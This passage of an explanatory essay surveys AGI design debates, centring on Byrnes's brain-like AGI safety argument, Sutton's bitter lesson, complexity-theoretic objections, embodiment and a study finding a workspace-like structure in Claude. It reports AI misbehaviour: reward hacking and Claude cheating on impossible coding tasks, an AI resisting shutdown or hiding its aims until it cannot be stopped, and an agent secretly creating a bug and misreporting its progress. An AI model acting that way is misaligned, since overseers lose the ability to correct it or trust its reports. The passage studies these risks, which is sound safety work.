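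Byrnes lists checking his own neuroscience as an open research problem. He knows of no careful review of it and says readers should discard the whole series if those claims turn out to be badly wrong. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a "remarkable synthesis", but its author was already sympathetic, having suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals.

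The safety argument doesn't depend on every detail being right. Developers who gave a reward function to an AI that learned from scratch would face the problem Byrnes describes even if human brains worked differently. The modular view would matter more if developers copied a human cortex closely, since they might copy some humane tendencies too.

### The safety argument

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI would be dangerous by default. His reasoning has four main steps:

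1. The AI's code has a slot for a reward function, which shapes what the AI comes to want.
2. Nothing forces the programmers to put anything humane in the slot.
3. A capable planner with long-range aims gains from having power and from staying switched on.
4. The methods that keep today's language models fairly well behaved may not work on such an AI.

Byrnes argues that if MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards, always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. The argument is convincing for programs of that kind. But a language model picks up many of its tendencies from the text it learns to predict, so the argument applies only to an AI that gets its aims mainly from rewards.

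Even a well-chosen reward function may not produce the intended aims. Suppose programmers punish an AI for every lie they detect. The AI may learn to dislike either lying or getting caught, because both fit the history of punishments. Byrnes therefore separates two tasks in *The technical alignment problem*. "Outer alignment" means making the reward function match the designers' intentions, and "inner alignment" means making what the AI learns to value match the reward function. The person who blames the mushrooms for her carsickness illustrates a failure of inner alignment.

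*Two subsystems* sorts possible drives by whether a capable AI would need them. It would probably need curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language, at least early in training. It could do without most other human drives, such as sympathy, guilt and the fear of spiders. Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a bank balance. Byrnes expects them to do this because it is easy and works well at first, though the bank-balance drive would stop working as intended once the AI was clever enough to hack into the bank.

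Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require kindness, citing the fact that some sociopaths are very capable. They can answer questions about ethics correctly and carry out elaborate plans, but ethical considerations don't move them. He bases this partly on a couple of people he has known, and he accepts that they have some social instincts. They also grew up in societies where most people were kinder than they were. Byrnes credits societies rather than individuals with inventing language and science, and a society made up entirely of sociopaths might have invented neither. However, an AI could learn from what people have already discovered, so it may not need the instincts that made those discoveries possible.

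Nothing in the technology seems to force humane drives into an AI, but customer demand might, because it gives companies a commercial reason to make their products helpful and obedient. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces those qualities, and commercial pressure alone would not supply that knowledge. Commercial pressure could also reward an AI for merely appearing obedient.

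**Power and self-preservation.** A robot that wants only to deliver coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence" because very different aims lead to the same intermediate goals. Byrnes stresses in his revised account that it isn't inevitable. It arises when an AI cares about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, because money and influence take time to become useful. An AI that cared only about answering the current question honestly would gain little from money or influence.

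Byrnes doubts that developers will settle for such an AI. It would achieve much less than one with long-range aims, so a less careful company could overtake them. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that every powerful AI must care only about future results. A person can want a promotion and still refuse to lie to get it, and an AI might combine the two kinds of preference too. Nobody yet knows how to produce that combination reliably. The remaining danger would depend on how strongly the AI cared about rules and how likely it was to succeed if it broke them.

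Byrnes distrusts the usual way of correcting an AI's mistakes, which is to turn the system off and change its rewards. Researchers could do this when a program learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles while on fire. A much better planner would foresee the correction, so it might hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Years of successful corrections would then be poor evidence that the next system was safe.

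This makes the argument hard to refute, because if it is right, a safe AI and a dangerous one that is waiting would both behave well. Researchers can still look for signs of hidden aims in systems too weak to do much harm, for example by testing whether a system behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching.

Byrnes thinks language models follow instructions sensibly mainly because they learn to imitate what people write. In his view, a brain-like AI would instead look for any plan with a high valence, including plans that no person would consider. He considers the two kinds of system so different that a method's success with one is hardly evidence that it would work with the other.

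The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because developers also train language models with rewards, and Claude has cheated on impossible programming tasks by exploiting the sort of loophole he expects. This supports his worry about rewards, but it also means researchers can study part of the problem, and test possible remedies, on existing models.

### Controlled aims or social instincts

The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* discusses two kinds of AI that Byrnes thinks developers could try to build. A "controlled AGI" would have aims its designers chose, such as being honest and helpful. A "social-instinct AGI" would develop its own values from innate drives like those behind human kindness.

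To build a controlled AGI, developers might show it labelled examples of helpfulness until it learned the concept, then give that concept a positive valence. This becomes difficult in unusual cases. For example, talking a devout person out of her belief in a god who doesn't exist fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest. A very capable AI would think of many actions that its training examples never covered, and Byrnes says he has no great ideas for how it should extend its concepts to them.

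An aim can also lose its meaning as the AI learns more. An AI that starts with a simple picture of people might aim to do whatever its supervisor wants. It might later discover that she wants several incompatible things, and its aim would not settle which to pursue.

Human social instincts are a precedent for a social-instinct AGI, because they have produced many decent people. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes expects people to have something similar. But programmers would need to know the rule such cells follow, and locating the cells doesn't reveal it.

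The rule also has to work without access to learned concepts. The steering subsystem has no built-in concept of a friend's sadness, so it needs a simpler signal to make that sadness matter. Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for faces and voices train a predictor that activates whenever a person thinks about someone else. If that predictor is active during a brief feeling of sadness, the sadness probably belongs to the other person, and an innate circuit can respond to it.

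In 2025 he proposed two drives of this general kind. "Sympathy reward" makes other people's pleasure feel good and their distress feel bad, and "approval reward" makes it feel good when others think well of us. Both are theories about the brain, and no one has identified the circuits for either.

Copying these instincts could fail in several ways. The circuits may be too complicated to work out in time, and developers have little reason to hurry if they can build a capable AI without them. The instincts also have unpleasant effects, as Byrnes connects sympathy reward with dehumanisation as well as compassion, and approval reward with status-seeking as well as respect for social norms. He suspects that their strength varies greatly between people and that some are almost absent in sociopaths. A copy with the right circuits but the wrong settings could therefore have a very different character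 from the one its designers wanted. Even an accurate copy would be in an unfamiliar position, since no person has been able to duplicate herself or think thousands of times faster than other people.

A good upbringing might not correct such faults. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes points out that a brain-like AI would keep learning after it left its training environment. He compares it to a child who moves to a distant city and drops the habits her parents taught her. He advises developers, as a first approximation, to ignore the AI's "childhood" and ask which behaviour its drives would favour in the real world. This may go too far, since many adults keep the religion they grew up with, and an AI's early values could affect which experiences it seeks later.

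Aims that keep an AI under its owner's control are easier to specify than social instincts, but an AI that obeys its owner is only as safe as the owner. Social instincts could give an AI its own reasons to refuse cruel orders, but also to refuse reasonable ones. Byrnes gives his top priority rating to two research topics: how human social instincts work and how an AI should extend its concepts.

### Designing the reward function

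Byrnes also wants researchers to treat the design of reward functions as a field in itself. He says reinforcement learning researchers have put far more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what to reward. LeCun's cost module also leaves open the question of what to reward.

One of Byrnes's proposals is to make rewards depend on what the AI is thinking as well as what it does. He believes that rewards based only on visible behaviour will always lead to a badly misaligned AGI, because they can't separate honesty from skilful deception. In people, guilt can make a plan unattractive even if nobody would ever find out. The thought assessors could help create a similar effect in an AI, because they already turn each thought into a list of simple predictions that a reward function could use. But if the AI learned which thoughts lowered its reward, it might pursue the same aim through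 thoughts that didn't.

*Steering subsystems* argues, more optimistically, that aligning a steering subsystem is somewhat simpler than aligning the whole system it steers. It also warns that developers may find it irresistible to add such subsystems to language models, which could make the models much more capable very quickly. Readers of Byrnes's series have discussed using a language model inside the steering subsystem to recognise kindness without anyone having to define it in code. The learning subsystem might then find situations that the language model wrongly scored as kind, much as Byrnes's imagined robot edited films until they scored higher than real happy people.

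### Hawkins's claim that a copied neocortex is safe

Jeff Hawkins, a brain researcher who founded the handheld computer company Palm, influenced Byrnes and divides the brain in much the same way. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, learns a model of the world but has no goals or values by itself. He attributes greed and the urge to survive to what he calls the "old brain", so he sees little danger in an AI that copies the neocortex without the old brain.

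An AI that acts needs a part that chooses between its thoughts, and the safety of the finished machine depends on that part. Hawkins expects future machines to have one but says little about its design. Byrnes paraphrases him as saying that a neocortex by itself does nothing dangerous, like a map lying on a table. Byrnes finds that reasonable but replies that the plan was never to build a neocortex by itself.

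Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "we" with the intelligent model in the neocortex, which hopes for a better future but is at the mercy of an ignorant old brain. If the neocortex has no values, it can't prefer a better future to a worse one.

Hawkins's claim could still be true of a system that people only consulted, as they would a map. In Byrnes's model, even thinking needs some guidance from drives, so such a system might not learn much. If it did work, its owners could make it more useful by adding goals, and they would again have to decide which ones.

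### Four doubts about reading an AI's mind

If researchers could see what a brain-like AI wanted, they could catch a mistake before it did any harm. This is the hope behind interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Byrnes supports such research and would use it as part of a plan, but he gives four reasons not to rely on it:

- Some learned knowledge may be impossible to put into words, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming.
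- An AI's world model would contain millions of entries, and careful study of one doesn't explain the others.
- The AI would keep learning, so any analysis would go out of date.
- A company that kept pausing its AI to inspect it could lose to one that let its AIs run at full speed.

The second doubt is serious if people do the reading, because one person spending a minute on each of a million entries would need about nine working years. Other AI systems could read much faster, but developers would then have to trust those systems. Researchers may also need to find only the entries that affect the AI's aims. The third doubt applies less to language agents with fixed weights and readable plans, but it would apply to them too if they began to learn continually. Rules requiring every company to carry out inspections could reduce the fourth doubt, which is about competition.

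### How soon it might happen

In the 2026 revision, Byrnes writes that he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between about 2031 and 2051. He adds that it could take more or less time, and ends with "Shrug". The range is a personal judgement, not a calculation.

He thinks it could be soon because builders would need to understand only how the brain learns, not everything it has learned, just as a programmer can train a network to recognise pictures without knowing how the trained network does it. He thinks builders could also leave out some parts, such as the cerebellum, since people born without one can live independently and hold a job. They might need only a few attempts to copy enough of the steering subsystem to make an AI intelligent, though not enough to make it safe. He expects engineering and training to add a couple of years. But he accepts that working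 out the brain's learning methods could take 5 years or 100, and the other estimates matter little until someone has done that.

Byrnes wants everyone to stop working on the details of those learning methods until safety research has made much more progress. One reader of the series objected that the details could matter for safety, because two systems with the same rewards and experiences might want different things if they learned in different ways. If the reader is right, researchers can't design a safe reward function without knowing the learning method it will be used with, and Byrnes's own programme needs some of the work he wants to postpone.

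## Does human-level AI need a designed mind?

Byrnes thinks builders could copy the way the brain learns without copying most of what it has learned. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, doubts that they should copy human thinking at all. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that rely on human knowledge.

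### The bitter lesson

Sutton's explanation starts with the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if the amount available were fixed, in which case the quickest way to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress later levels off, and somebody else overtakes the program by using search or learning on a larger scale.

The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained neural networks replaced hand-written searches for edges and simple shapes.

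Sutton chose these examples after he knew which methods had won. All four fields also have a clear measure of success and plenty of data or easily generated practice games, which much of human life lacks. He also gives no date for "in the long run", so a supporter can dismiss any success of a hand-designed system as temporary.

The record since 2019 nevertheless largely supports Sutton's view. Language models gained most of their abilities from larger networks, more data and more training, and nobody wrote them rules for mathematics or programming. The table gives three measures. The first is a set of research-level mathematics problems, with results from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The second is ARC Prize's set of puzzle games. The third, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success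 rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness for the later result | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released in 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |

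The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different sets of problems because Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark, corrected many errors between the two tests. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

AI agents still struggle with long projects when they work without help. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Models also still learn little while they work. More computation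 may solve both problems, as Sutton would predict, or developers may have to design a new kind of memory.

A common reply to Sutton is that search, memory and attention are designed structures too. Vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat in one corner can also do so in another. Language models use attention, which scores earlier pieces of text for their relevance to the current one and combines what the network stored about them. People had to invent both methods, because faster computers alone would not have produced them.

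This is true, but Sutton allows for it. He wants builders to put in "only the meta-methods" that let a system make its own discoveries. Applied to cognitive architectures, his objection is mainly to hand-written content, such as Soar's thousands of rules. Soar also searches when it reaches an impasse and learns through chunking, which is closer to what he recommends, but more computing power does not supply the everyday knowledge that Soar lacks.

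Sutton also warns against "building in how we think we think", which does apply to architectures. A designer can still defend a separate memory or a planning module, but has to argue that the system works better with it and keeps improving as computing power grows, because resemblance to a human mind is not enough.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concluded from a mathematical proof that learning from data could never produce a human-like mind. If they are right, Sutton's examples are irrelevant. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, but argue that making a machine that thinks like a person is possible in principle and hopeless in practice.

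Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour. She can sample as many pairs as she likes from a distribution, D. Each pair consists of a situation, s, written as a string of n bits, and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, A, no longer than some limit, K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the subset that is human-like in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

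Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this in a reasonable time as situations get more complex. They start from a different problem, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The task is to tell, from sample questions and their yes-or-no answers, whether a short, fast program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

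Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it Hirahara's samples, let it produce a program, and test that program on new samples. If the program did better than a coin toss, the first case would be true. If repeated attempts failed, the second case would almost certainly be true. A fast solution to Dr Ingenia's problem would therefore give a fast solution to Hirahara's. Computer scientists believe, though they haven't proved, that problems this hard have no fast solution.

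In practice, "intractable" means that the time needed grows explosively as the situation gets more complex. If the time doubled with every extra bit needed to describe the situation, a 20-bit situation would take about a million steps. A 100-bit situation would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰, or 40,000 years on a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like only until somebody tests it properly.

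*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal version, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof relies on this broader definition because it applies Dr Ingenia's learning method to Hirahara's samples, and nobody has shown that those samples resemble human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on everything else would not help with Hirahara's problem, so there would be no contradiction.

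Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics in the proof does not depend on the data being about people. If the proof worked, the same steps could be applied to the labels for photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, to prove that no machine could learn to label them. Neural networks were already doing this in 2012. The steps would also prove that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

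Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones whose results are impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually write down intermediate steps, which make the procedure easier to learn, and that they may mostly follow procedures already available as computer code. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-like thinking.

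His objection succeeds, and the theorem then shows only what researchers already knew, that no single method can learn everything. A learner needs some built-in bias towards the kinds of pattern it will meet, such as the bias convolution gives a vision network. This supports the reply to Sutton that some design is unavoidable, though the bias need not copy anything in the human mind. Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would not favour designed architectures, because Dr Ingenia may use any method to turn her data into a program, including writing production rules and fitting them to what people do.

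### Whether a mind needs a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that researchers should build complete simple creatures before attempting reasoning, rather than start with rules or data. In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks (1991) pointed out that evolution spent billions of years producing animals that could move around and survive, and comparatively little time getting from apes to language and science. He inferred that perceiving and acting are the hard part.

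Brooks's robots had no central model of the world and no separate planner. In one, the lowest layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors, and a higher layer could override a lower one. If someone stepped in front of the robot, the lowest layer reacted without waiting for a plan. Earlier robots that modelled a room before moving could take hours to cross it.

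This worked well for tasks in which everything the robot needed to know was in front of it. It is much less suited to planning a journey for next week or working out what an absent friend believes, and Brooks's layers never grew into a system that could do such things. In the later, more modest form of the objection, a mind may use internal models but needs a body to give them meaning.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two stranded people send each other. When a bear attacks, one of them asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

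Language models can now give sensible advice about sticks and bears. The comparison is not exact, because they have read far more than two people's messages and many also process images. Still, text evidently contains more about the physical world than the story suggests. The objection is strongest for skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, because text contains less about them.

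The usual reply is that a computer can simulate a body. When a hand touches the glass, the brain receives only nerve signals from the hand. If a simulator produced the same signals, and changed them correctly whenever the brain moved the hand, the brain could learn the same things. Spaun already controls a simulated arm.

Nobody disputes this in principle, but the simulation has to be accurate. A robot hand that practises with simulated glasses can learn to depend on an error in the simulated friction, and then drop real ones. Developers can add recordings from real robots, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2-AC. Signals from inside the body, such as hunger or pain, are easy to generate, but somebody has to decide what goals those signals should give the system, which is the problem Psi's designers and Byrnes face.

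Some philosophers and neuroscientists would say that a simulated hunger signal can't replace a living body that can starve. That may matter for whether a machine feels anything, but it is harder to see which tasks the machine couldn't do as a result. If the definition of human-level AI includes plumbing and nursing, robots would be necessary. The embodiment objection therefore gives builders a reason to supply more kinds of experience, but not to divide the mind into particular parts.

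### Global workspace theory and LIDA

Another possibility is that a system needs mind-like structure but acquires it through training. The best evidence for this comes from research on a theory of consciousness.

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information competes to enter a shared workspace, which holds a small amount at a time and broadcasts it to all the processors. If a cook smells gas, for example, the smell displaces her thoughts about dinner from the workspace. She can then say that she smells gas, remember where the valve is and reach for it, although speech, memory and movement depend on different processors. On this theory, she is conscious of the smell because it has entered the workspace.

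Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They propose that neurons with long connections do the broadcasting in the brain, and that entry to the workspace should be sudden. When a picture is just bright enough to notice, brain activity about a quarter of a second later either spreads widely or dies away, with little in between. They call the sudden spread "ignition".

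The computer scientist Stan Franklin built the theory into a cognitive architecture, LIDA, on which Baars also worked. LIDA grew out of a program that helped the US Navy assign sailors to new jobs. It repeats a cognitive cycle several times a second. First it interprets its input and retrieves related memories to form a picture of the current situation. Small programs then look for items that matter, such as a threat or something unexpected, and group them into coalitions. LIDA broadcasts the contents of the strongest coalition to all its memory systems and to the part that selects actions. The broadcast also determines what LIDA learns, so it retains little of what it has not attended to.

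In LIDA, programmers wrote the competition, the broadcast and the rule that learning follows attention. Language models have none of these as separate components.

### A workspace that emerged in training

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar to a global workspace had developed in Claude without anyone designing it. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important tests on other Claude models.

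A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text it keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and adds to. The last layer's version of the list determines the next word, but the versions in the middle are not readable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how a small change to the list at a middle layer affects the last layer, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

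J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The method multiplies a middle layer's list of numbers by J, then applies the model's usual conversion from numbers to words. The result ranks words by how strongly the list disposes the model to say them. J is an average across texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J. Each word has its own direction in the model's activity, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a few of these directions can form.

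The researchers can also use the lens to change the model's activity. If the list contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", they can swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. They used such swaps, along with the lens's readings, to test for five properties of a workspace.

| Property | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report what is in it | Asked it to think of a sport, then swapped "soccer" for "rugby" | It named rugby |
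| The model can put things there deliberately | Told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the middle layers |
| Reasoning uses it | Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapped "spider" for "ant" | The answer changed from 8 to 6 |
| Many processes can use the same item | Swapped "France" for "China" in several questions | It gave China's capital, language and continent |
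| Routine processing does not need it | Gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" | It said the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish |

These are illustrations, and the method often failed in larger trials. In 50 questions like the one about the spider, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time. In the fourth test, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

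A comparison between the J-space and the rest of the model's activity is more persuasive. For each of many concepts, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6% or 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside it at the same strength.

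The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space directions across many layers. Claude could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Anthropic's summary that Claude had "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is a little too broad, because Claude kept much more of its ability to solve school mathematics problems when it could write out the steps. The text then held the intermediate results in place of the J-space.

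Suppression also changed how Claude wrote about its own experience, from describing feelings to describing its processing more mechanically. But its descriptions of a person opening an unexpected letter changed in the same way, so the result concerns how Claude describes experience in general and is not evidence that Claude has any.

### How closely it resembles the human workspace

The J-space has a limited capacity. About 25 word directions are active at once, but they often describe the same thing, so Dehaene and Naccache report an estimate of about six separate ideas, compared with the three or four that people can hold. There is also some sign of ignition, because when the researchers fed in a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 40% of the way through represented one country or the other.

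The differences are large too. Activity in the brain circulates, which lets a person hold a thought for as long as she likes. Within one pass, Claude's activity moves only forwards through a fixed number of layers, so Claude has to write words and read them back to think for longer. It can also look up exactly what it represented earlier in a text, whereas human working memory fades in seconds. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations, but they still call the finding a landmark. Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI and also contributed to the commentary, are less sure that the J-space is a workspace and remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences.

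The lens misses a good deal. It can identify only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, which is the binding problem that Spaun's designers solved with circular convolution. Its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the workspace is absent there or the lens fails to detect it. They also don't know what determines which information enters the workspace, whereas in LIDA a programmer could find this in the code.

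Most of this evidence comes from a company that studied its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model, according to the commentary's introduction.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking, one that both brains and machines arrive at. If so, designers such as Franklin identified something that capable systems need, but builders may not have to put it in by hand. The case for independent discovery is weakened by the fact that Claude learned from text written by people who have such workspaces, so it may have picked up the organisation of human thought along with the words. Engineers also supplied part of the structure, because the list that every layer can read and add to is already a shared channel, although training produced the selective use of it.

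The finding also gives developers a new way to check and influence a model. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to summarise its progress on a task in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. Gurnee and colleagues had trained a version of the model to discuss its principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask. Nobody asked during the test, but the training still lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed words such as "honest" and "ethical" from the trained model's J-space, the score rose to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked by changing what the model silently considered. But routine processing bypasses the J-space, and a harmful habit might too if training had made it automatic. Gurnee and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the lens alone.

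### Scoring AI on human abilities

Finding a single mechanism, such as a workspace, doesn't establish which human abilities a system has. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a way to measure them. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human intelligence tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a system's total score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

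| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are now out of date, since GPT-5 came out more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, still relied on published results from 2024 and 2025. It calls the pattern "jagged", with high scores for knowledge and serious gaps in more basic abilities such as storing memories.

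The total score is easy to misread. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the large gains on FrontierMath since then could not raise its successors' scores. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet it would not remember what its colleagues had told it the day before, which would disqualify it from many jobs.

Soar has almost the opposite profile, with lasting memories but little common sense, which fits Rosenbloom's comparison of the two kinds of system. The contrast leaves open how to fill the gap in a language model's memory. Developers could add a designed store, as most harnesses do, or find a way for the network to keep learning safely while people use it. The two solutions would score the same on a test of abilities if they worked equally well.

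*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies another gap in the 2025 definition, which leaves out the ability to act independently and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. An adult who could do every part of her job, but only when told which part to do next, would get full marks on a test that gave her one question at a time, but her employer would still need a second person to run the project.
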